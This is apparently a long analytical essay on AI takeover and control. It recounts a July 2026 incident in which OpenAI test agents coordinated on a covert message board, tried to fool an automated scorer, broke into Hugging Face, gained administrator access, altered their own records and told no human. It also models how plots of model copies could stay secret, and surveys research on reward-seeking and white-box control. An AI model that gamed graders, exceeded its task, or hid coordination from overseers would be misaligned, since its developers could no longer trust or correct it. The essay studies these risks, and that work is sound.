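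Belrose and Pope call the human brain a black box and an AI model a white box. Parents and teachers can only work on a child from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers have far more direct means. They can see every weight in a model and calculate how to change it, using a method called gradient descent. They first define a loss, *L*, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what they want. Each step of training then changes every weight *w* according to the rule

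*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The last term measures how much the loss would change if that one weight changed slightly, and *η* sets the size of the step. An officer's superiors cannot adjust his brain in this way.

Belrose and Pope argue that if a model were secretly planning to kill its makers, training would tend to dismantle the plan, because the same circuitry could instead be used to improve the model's performance. Supporters also expect training to favour a model that just behaves well, because it needs fewer steps of calculation than one that holds a hidden goal and works out each time that good behaviour would serve it.

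Training changes a model's weights only in ways that lower the loss on its training tasks. If a hidden aim leads the model to do those tasks well, training may strengthen that aim. So the argument holds only if there is an easier way to get the same score and the model learns it before the hidden aim becomes established.

AI systems are also easier to test. The secret police in Luttwak's account can tempt an officer with a fake plot, but he may see through it, and he will remember it afterwards. Developers can present a fake plot to a model, reset it so that it remembers nothing, change one sentence and try again thousands of times. They control everything the model reads, and whatever they learn applies to every copy. Spending $50 million to make one person obedient would hardly ever be worthwhile, but the same sum spent on a model might make a whole workforce obedient.

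Some supporters of this view warn that the easier AI systems are to control, the more power they give to the governments, companies and rich individuals who own them. Easier control would make a seizure of power by an AI system less likely, but it would help the human leader in the Forethought report, who replaces soldiers and officials with obedient machines.

### Replies to the white-box argument

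Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered the essay in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He agreed that having a model's weights is a reason for hope, but saw a huge gap between having them and understanding what goes on inside. He thought the slow pace of interpretability research undermines that hope. Byrnes argued that if an aeroplane always tilted to the left in thin air, its designers could probably find out why quite quickly, whereas it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model reliably answers "apple" where "banana" would also fit.

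Belrose's defence, in the discussion below Byrnes's post, rests on optimisation, the ability to calculate which changes to a model will improve its behaviour. Developers can do this without understanding the model, so they may not need to know how a plot works to train it away. But they do need a measure that gets worse when the model plots. Finnveden's worry about monitors applies here too, since gradient descent lacks that measure if human reviewers cannot recognise an attack.

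Byrnes also doubts that the argument would hold for AI systems unlike today's language models. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the millions of thoughts they have in the meantime do not erase it. A system that learned continually, as people do, might do the same. Developers also could not repeat tests on exactly the same system, because it would change slightly whenever it learned something. Belrose denied that her argument depends on language models. She thinks it covers any AI system that developers shape by white-box optimisation.

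Children may also be a poor guide to AI systems. Belrose and Pope reasoned that if crude methods work on children, precise ones should work on AI systems. Byrnes attributes most of the crude methods' success with children to inborn, evolved drives such as compassion, which nobody yet knows how to program. An AI system would not have those drives unless training happened to produce something similar.

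Some hope that people can keep control as AI systems improve by using each generation of controllable models to help control the next. In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Mikhail Samin replies that someone must explain how a system less capable than a human could control a more capable one. Without that explanation, a long record of controlling weaker systems proves little. Another critic was willing to consider the idea but thought it far too optimistic to expect a failure rate below 1 per cent without a more detailed plan.

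Byrnes would still expect a takeover to be likely even if control were technically easy, because not everyone would use the methods. Somebody who badly wants to win a war or make a fortune may build a system that pursues that goal just as hard. Others may think it wrong to create minds that only serve, or may want to see what happens. The rest of the world would then have to defend itself against these uncontrolled systems.

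Belrose and Pope wrote when most people encountered AI models as chatbots. OpenAI's full access to the weights of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not prevent the break-in, but the company could still study the agents, retrain them and shut them down. No government can do this with a network of disloyal officers. Such access makes containment possible if someone looks in the right place in time.

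### Five disputed points

People who expect snowballing and people who expect containment part ways on five points:

1. They disagree about shared goals. Identical weights may give copies the same aim in the world, or the aim may come to depend on each copy's instructions and history. Copies that do share an aim must also keep to one plan, which Hanson thought a separate problem.

2. They disagree about growth and speed. Finnveden thinks AI systems that improve their successors could pull far ahead of everyone else. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such "fast takeoff" scenarios, though they do not claim that progress will stop. Slower growth would give people more chances to notice an attempt and respond.

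3. Deterrence is in dispute because AI systems may not mind deletion. Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic case for AI risk leans heavily on systems being able to take over very easily, and by many routes. If they cannot, the choice becomes much more complicated for them.

4. On inspection, the question is whether developers can find a dangerous aim, or train it away unseen, before a model is capable enough to hide it. Developers would also have to go on checking when a clean result would let them release a product sooner.

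5. Nobody doubts that AI systems physically depend on people today. The camps differ over whether people could find the right machines and bring themselves to switch them off, and over how soon automated factories and power stations might run without human workers.

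## What 1,200 OpenAI agents did together in July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, worked together for days on a project that no person had given them, and broke into another company along the way. Both camps can cite this episode, because the agents built a large organisation and none of them informed on the others, but they were trying to pass a test and ran on computers that people could switch off.

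The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, read the agents' messages and chains of thought. OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, 26 August, covers a longer period and more of the damage.

### A test with impossible tasks

To measure how well its models could attack software, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks may be impossible because the weakness can't be exploited. There were 198 tasks in the set that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

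From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each was supposed to work without access to the other agents or the internet. OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it let some agents run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public could also use.

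The agents did share an internal store from which they could fetch software. During training in May, earlier agents had started leaving one another notes there. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of improvised communication, and that the more serious cases became much more frequent as training went on.

OpenAI staff saw several warning signs. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the notes and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and resumed testing two days after opening a security investigation. The leaders who handled the crash did not realise how much the agents had been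 communicating.

### From a request for help to a division of labour

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the rebuilt store. Another agent found the messages and wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

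PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, a few hours apart. Agents often understood messages that looked too short to make sense to anyone else. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks. If so, shared weights helped the agents communicate with much less explanation, whether or not they also gave the agents similar goals.

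Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's automated scorer checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the scorer to detect this and fail it. Most of their work over the next few days went into getting past this imagined check.

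About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and it became the board's main coordinator. It gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.

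But the group did not depend on it for long. Its share of assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July, as other coordinators became active. Unlike Luttwak's plotters, these agents settled their roles as they went along, on a board that any agent could read.

They also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim a piece of work, ask the others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not answering. A teammate looked up what the team had done the last time, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The agent responsible for the file later came back and thanked the teammate.

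At other times the rules failed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. Another asked everyone to wait, but somebody then overwrote its work, and the agent suspected carelessness or malice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a similar complaint about an agent that had ignored requests to pause its programs, which were blocking a shared queue.

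Agents could not be sure who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had sent a total of 429 signed messages.

Hanson had warned that a group with one set of values might still fail to act as one agent, and these copies did interfere with one another, though they found partial remedies within days. It is less clear how much their organisation achieved. The investigators think the group did things no single agent could have done, but it never found a general way past the imagined check, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

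### How the attack drew in 700 agents

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents thought it might hold records of other test runs, or clues to how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private information. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers and began assigning others to different parts of the attack.

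According to OpenAI, the agents could at first run commands in only one place, but gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also obtained passwords and keys for many of the company's internal services and downloaded four private collections of its code.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90 per cent of them joined, though some may have done so only briefly. Participation was about 20 per cent until an agent confirmed that the first method worked, then rose steeply. Including later arrivals, about 700 agents took part.

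This looks like the tipping that Singh and Christiano describe, in which signs of success persuade undecided people to join. Unlike Singh's officers, the agents had no punishment to fear for staying out, but the attack had become the most promising project on the board.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

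| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or the division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

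About 60 of the 100 were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records. OpenAI's technical report instead describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The investigators' explanation fits better, since most of the agents already had the right flag. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) cites the investigators as saying that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had earned the flag.

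Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Then an agent with no more authority than it had posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI concluded that its agents were too ready to adopt goals from one another. This tendency would help a plot spread, but it would also let an outsider mislead the plotters.

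### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could ruin an agent's chance of passing its task, or end its run. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One volunteer received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

Another agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. A fellow agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the reluctant agent was poisoned anyway and that the result could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent weighed the budget it would lose against "continuity and fairness" and decided to go ahead, although the investigators could not confirm that it did. In an earlier case, a volunteer announced a dangerous experiment and was not heard from again. Within ten minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat the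 experiment.

Most of these agents had little to lose by then, because they were running out of budget or were convinced that the scorer would fail them. One agent with a very large budget agreed to end its run early, but only after reasoning that the value of carrying on was "maybe already near zero". The agent that had first proposed this kind of experiment backed out of its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the group. So the agents cared somewhat about their own results, and gave them up most readily when those results already seemed lost.

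Agents also helped each other in smaller ways. They posted discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some handed on their notes as their runs ended. The investigators noticed no agents that took from the board while leaving the general work to others, a problem Sotala expected copies with a single goal to avoid. These agents did not obviously have a single goal, since each had its own task to pass, but they shared a scorer, and a method for fooling it would have helped them all. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams, and it thinks this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to be working alone.

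### The agents that objected, and the people nobody told

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that saw that another agent had uploaded harmful data to Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious and refused to join the attack. OpenAI reports that some agents "walked away" from the group and that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, but does not say how many did either.

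Other agents rejected some tactics but continued the attack. One kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Another found a way to send email and asked on the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. Both of these agents were working from a computer that the group had broken into.

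No agent alerted a human. The investigators searched all the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had and found three to six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others noted that there was no user to tell and did not look for another way to reach someone. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though it were the proper authority.

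This is the most striking fact of the incident for people who expect snowballing, because human plots often fail when someone talks. It is weaker evidence because OpenAI had given the agents no obvious channel for reporting, and because 1,200 agents built from two models are far from independent witnesses. But an agent that could break into a company's servers could probably have found a way to leave the company's staff a message.

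### How the attack ended, and what came after

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. Nobody has publicly explained why. The investigators think an outside process probably ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed a shared deadline. Most of the agents probably never got to submit an answer.

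The attack slowed but did not stop. OpenAI's timeline shows the remaining agents collecting credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions later that day and downloading source code early on 13 July. Hugging Face then cut off their access, which did more to protect it than the loss of the coordinators had. Some of the agents noticed that their keys no longer worked, and one posted the news to the board.

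OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems. On 13 July, they gained administrator access to the software store. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model, in a separate test, found keys and code that earlier agents had left there and used them to get the same access. Other agents had also rediscovered the message board and taken up signing messages. By the end of that day, agents had gained full control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

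These later agents didn't need a surviving leader to invite them in, because the earlier ones had left written instructions and working tools. The later agents ran on different weights, but that made little difference. Stopping every copy that takes part in an attempt may therefore not be enough if the next copies can read what the earlier ones wrote.

A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven days after the board began. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read the stored secrets and created a new administrator account. On 20 July, staff disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. That day they also connected the activity to Hugging Face, nine days after an agent first ran commands on the company's servers.

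By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the attack. Four days later, it shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed. Neither report shows any sign that the agents resisted being shut down, and people had the means to stop them once they understood what was happening. OpenAI has since tested its current monitors, which read agents' chains of thought, on records of the incident. It says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors of this kind in July but was not running them on these tests.

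### How far the evidence reaches

The agents were trying to pass a test. Nothing in their chains of thought suggests that they aimed to control OpenAI, let alone a country, and the path to takeover that Cotra describes would need agents that carried on after the test ended. They usually tried to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. In one of the worst exceptions, an agent attached a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code. Still, the agents sought credentials, computers and administrator rights to help them pass, and the same things would be useful to agents with larger aims.

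Most of the agents that OpenAI launched took no part in this. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of them used the board and no more than 3.5 per cent joined the attack. Most of the rest may never have come across the board, so they can't be counted as having refused. Agents were more likely to find it if they had a hard task and a long time to work on it. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group.

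OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents get, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. These results are early, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring people. Impossible tasks are also not that rare. Developers cannot always tell in advance which tasks have a solution, and some impossible ones had slipped into the same model's training in May.

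The independent investigation had limits. Its three members spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied computing for their analysis that they valued at about $400,000. Their agreement covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. That left out most of the earlier message boards and all of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster. They also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

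OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. Neither report gives the full wording of the agents' instructions, as Forlini also noted. The investigators say the instructions clearly ruled out other ways of getting the flag.

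The investigators could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The first batches of transcripts held only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and the final set still lacked a little under a tenth of it. Some agents had also altered parts of their own records. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they could have missed subtler ones.

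Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so nobody could have read them all in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cotra said they could not guarantee its honesty, and some of the attackers ran on the same model. They never caught it lying, but it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Its summary of the malicious code change did not make clear that the change's description was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the agent had obtained approval from the message board.

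## Do copies of one model share goals and keep to one plan?

Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face, and others later read the records for the July investigation. All of these copies ran on the same weights, but it doesn't follow that they wanted the same thing. The case for snowballing depends on the assumption that copies share goals.

Two copies with the same weights have the same disposition, meaning that given exactly the same text, any particular reply is as likely from one as from the other. Their replies may still differ, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. But they share a goal for the world only if both would work towards the same state of affairs, no matter which of them brought it about.

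Opposing sides in a lawsuit could each hire a copy of a model trained to argue for whichever side hires it. The copies would have the same disposition, and if they swapped clients they would swap arguments. But one would be trying to win damages and the other would be trying to prevent that, so they would share no goal.

### Identical goals that conflict

Copies can have the same conflict without any client if each one's goal refers to itself. Suppose copies A and B both aim to "maximise my own score", and their scores depend only on a single prize. Whatever one gains, the other loses. If both aimed instead for "a copy of this model wins the prize", they would have no reason to compete for it.

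Self-referring goals do not always put copies in conflict. The July agents were scored separately, so one agent's pass did not hurt the others, and a trick that fooled the scorer would have helped them all. Agents that cared only about their own scores could therefore have shared tips as readily as agents with a shared goal. Self-referring and shared goals lead to different behavior when helping another agent means giving something up.

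Suppose an agent has a chance *q* of passing its task. It could run a dangerous experiment that would give up that chance but raise the chances of *m* other agents by *d* each. If it cares only about its own score, it refuses whenever *q* is above zero, but if it wants as many agents as possible to pass, it accepts whenever *md* is greater than *q*. With 500 other agents and a gain of one percentage point each, *md* is 5, so an agent that wants the most passes would run the experiment even if it were otherwise certain to pass.

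The July agents fit neither description well. Most volunteers already estimated *q* to be close to zero, where even a selfish agent has nothing to lose. The agent that backed out of its own experiment had estimated the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20 per cent and the benefit at less than 5 per cent. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, it does not multiply that benefit by the hundreds of agents that might have used the result.

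Other agents did take risks that could not benefit them. They set small programs, which the investigators call trip-wires, that would report how the scorer worked, but only after the agent's own run had ended. The reports could only help agents that were still running, and a faulty trip-wire could make the agent that set it fail. One agent noted that it would never see the result and called the act "altruistic". But an agent that had found a way into some of Hugging Face's data considered keeping the method off the board until it had read what it wanted, in case many other agents used the method and someone blocked it.

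Copies of two models worked side by side on the board, so a copy did not need to share the others' weights to join in. The models may have differed in how readily they attacked. OpenAI searched for use of the board and found 1,196 transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 122 of these, or about 10 per cent, but for only about 5 per cent of the attackers. The comparison is rough because Sol's copies may have run at different times from the other model's or had smaller budgets.

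The incident also had no control group. Testing whether models favour their own copies would require putting an agent in the same situation twice, once among copies of itself and once among unrelated models, and comparing how much it gave up for the others. In July, the agents were copies of one model, but they also had similar tasks, a shared scorer and training in teamwork, any of which might explain the cooperation.

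### How likely a plot is to leak

Even copies with imperfectly shared goals could keep a secret much better than people. Take a plot with 700 members, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face, and give each member a 0.5 per cent chance of informing. If the members decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is

0.995^700 ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent. On average such a plot has 3.5 informers, and it needs to have none.

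Now suppose that the 700 members are copies of one model whose disposition nobody knows. There is a 90 per cent chance that the model never informs, and a 10 per cent chance that it is the sort of model whose copies each inform 5 per cent of the time. The average rate is still 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent, but the chance of secrecy is now

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95^700 ≈ 0.90

The average number of informers is still 3.5, but nine times in ten there are none, and one time in ten there are about 35.

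The exact figures don't matter much. Call the copies' common rate of informing *p* and the number of copies *n*. For a known *p*, the chance of secrecy is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is uncertain, the chance of secrecy is the average of that expression over the possible values of *p*. Plotted against *p*, the expression is a curve that sags in the middle, and the average of a sagging curve is never lower than its value at the average *p*. In symbols, with E for the average,

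E[(1 − *p*)^*n*] ≥ (1 − E[*p*])^*n*

So for any given average rate, doubt about a disposition that all the members share makes it more likely that the plot stays secret.

The table extends the example to plots of other sizes. In the last column, the members are split equally among five models, each with a separate 90 per cent chance of never informing.

| Members | Chance of secrecy if each decides independently | If all are copies of one model | If they are copies of five models |
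|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| 100 | 61% | 90% | 72% |
| 700 | 3% | 90% | 59% |
| 1,200 | 0.2% | 90% | 59% |

Every extra 138 or so independent members halve the chance of secrecy. With copies of one model, the number of members soon stops mattering. If the model is disposed to inform, 14 copies are enough to make a leak more likely than not, and if it isn't, a million copies are no more likely to leak than ten. Adding different models is what endangers the plot. With ten models instead of five, the chance of secrecy falls to about 35 per cent. This assumes that the models' dispositions are unrelated, which, as Finnveden pointed out, is doubtful for models that one company trained in much the same way.

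Human plots are closer to the column for independent members. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, mathematically modeled how long a conspiracy can last before somebody exposes it. He applied the model to four popular theories, which hold that NASA staged the moon landings, that scientists made up climate change, that the authorities are hiding the harm vaccines do, and that powerful interests are keeping a cancer cure from the public. He found that all four conspiracies would soon have failed, even on generous assumptions about how well people keep secrets, and concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable.

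That figure may be unreliable. In the *Reader Comments* (2016) of PLOS ONE, which published the study, the economist Richard Tol called several of its equations flawed, and another reader called the values Grimes used in them "completely unsupportable". The philosophical critique *Do conspiracies tend to fail?* also finds serious faults in the study and argues more broadly that it is hard to know how many conspiracies succeed. Researchers can study only the conspiracies that have been exposed, so a leak rate based on them is probably too high.

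People are not fully independent either. The officers in Singh's account watch one another and tend to join the winning side together, and a common fear or loyalty can keep a whole regiment quiet. A human plot of 700 might therefore have a better chance than 3 per cent. But its members have had different lives, and one may have a brother in the palace guard or a grudge against the ringleader. Copies of a model differ only in what they have read and done since they started running.

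### What the silence of July 2026 can prove

None of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board alerted a human. If each agent had the same chance *p* of doing so and decided independently, the chance that none would do so is (1 − *p*)^1200. This is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.25 per cent, and lower when *p* is higher, so the upper bound on the rate would be 0.25 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

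The bound holds only if the agents decided independently. Suppose the 1,200 agents fell into ten groups, each of which would have informed or kept quiet as one. Their silence would then amount to ten observations and rule out only rates of informing above 26 per cent. If there were two groups, one for each model, the upper bound would be 78 per cent, which is almost uninformative.

The agents had different tasks and found the board at different times. At least one refused to join the attack, while hundreds took part. But they had similar instructions, read the same messages and mostly ran on one model.

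Only a handful of agents even considered alerting someone. Nearly all the others kept quiet without weighing loyalty to the group against duty to the company, because the question never came up in their written reasoning. One agent that saw a private key exposed in some logs did call for urgent containment, but it addressed the call to the message board.

Agents that tend to raise the alarm in the wrong place might be easy to redirect. If their shared instructions had named a person to contact, the agent that raised the alarm might have written to that person, and many other copies might have too, because they all receive the same instructions. Nobody has published a rerun of the incident with such an instruction, so this is a guess. But a plotter who counted on copies staying silent, as they did in July, would also be guessing, because that incident involved two models in one setting.

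### What training makes uniform

A model gets whatever goals it has from training. For AI agents, much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model may end up pursuing what its developers intended, or doing whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Researchers call the second kind of model a reward-seeker. It is hard to spot because it behaves just like a model with the intended goals whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

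Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained both copies a little further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

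| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of o3 often stated in its chain of thought that it was choosing what the grader wanted. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests on minor style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

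The two late copies illustrate how sharing a disposition differs from sharing goals. They started from the same weights and had the same tendency to please the grader, but they did opposite things because they held different beliefs about what would please it. The goal "do what my grader rewards" also refers to whichever copy holds it, and each copy may have its own grader. Højmark and colleagues also count a system that monitors a model at work as a grader. If one reward-seeking copy is set to write code and another to catch it cheating, the two become opponents, at least as long as somebody can recognise and reward a good catch.

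Copies could also become allies if seizing one scoring system would give them all full marks. Each would then have its own reason to help, as in Christiano's account of systems that join a takeover to pursue separate goals. Højmark and colleagues mention that a reward-seeker might, at the extreme, try to take over the process that rewards it.

Their test cannot show why a model wants approval. A model might want approval for its own sake, in which case it would have nothing definite to pursue once nobody was grading it. Cotra's scenario requires a hidden group of copies to carry on after the test, but copies of this model would have no reason to. A model might also seek approval to protect some further aim, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. Every copy might then share that aim, and the copies would pass or fail the test exactly as copies that want approval for its own sake would.

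Reward-seeking may not be a trait of all such models either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect seen in o3. This was one person's course project.

There is a theoretical argument that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 rounds of training evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that earns reward in only one kind of task can be reinforced in at most 100 rounds, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety in the tasks can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at the start.

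Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The paper's main contribution is a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the prediction is right, training on more kinds of task will make models more consistent from one setting to the next. But the goal they held consistently would refer to each copy's own grader.

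Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common a trait is:

change = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

Here *z* is 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, *w* is the attempt's success, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait tend to succeed more often than those without it. Suppose that five of ten attempts succeed, and that the trait appears in four of the successes and two of the failures, or 60 per cent of all attempts. Dividing the covariance of 0.1 by the average success of 0.5 gives a change of 0.2. If the model then imitated only its successes, the trait would appear in 80 per cent of attempts, even if it had not helped cause any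 of those successes.

In the paper's simplest experiment, reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers varied how common a separate trait was among good actions. The trait spread when it was more common among good actions than bad ones, and declined when it was less common. If no attempt showed the trait, training could not produce it. A readiness to help other agents could spread this way if it happened to accompany success, and every copy of the finished model would then have it. That would make the copies easier to recruit without giving them a shared goal.

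### Character that depends on the setting

Developers try to give a model a character that stays the same in any situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's early attempts fell short. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. This worked well enough for chat, but when the models acted as agents in fictional test dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research.

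In one test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though the weights were the same in every case. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that, under another name, the model partly drops its trained character and behaves as it would expect an AI in a dramatic story to behave.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in dilemmas much like those in the tests. In some of these, the AI could sabotage a rival AI to advance its own assigned goal. The average rate of misbehaviour over three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 per cent. However, training on examples this close to the tests did not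 reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations.

Training carried over better to other situations when the researchers used chats in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These chats improved test results as much as the larger set did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, helped as well. Combined with stories about admirable AIs, these documents cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent.

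Broad training of this kind is possible but seems hard to do reliably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote seven months later that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So a developer cannot infer from a model's good behaviour in many chats how it will act among a thousand agents on a message board. Plotters would face the same uncertainty, because a copy that joined them in one setting might refuse in another where its training had worked.

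A new model is less certain to share an earlier model's goals, even if the two had some of the same training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained each of two models on documents about a different specification of how a model should act, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values. A hidden group that wanted to recruit its company's next model therefore could not rely on shared final training to give that model the group's values.

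### From a shared goal to one plan

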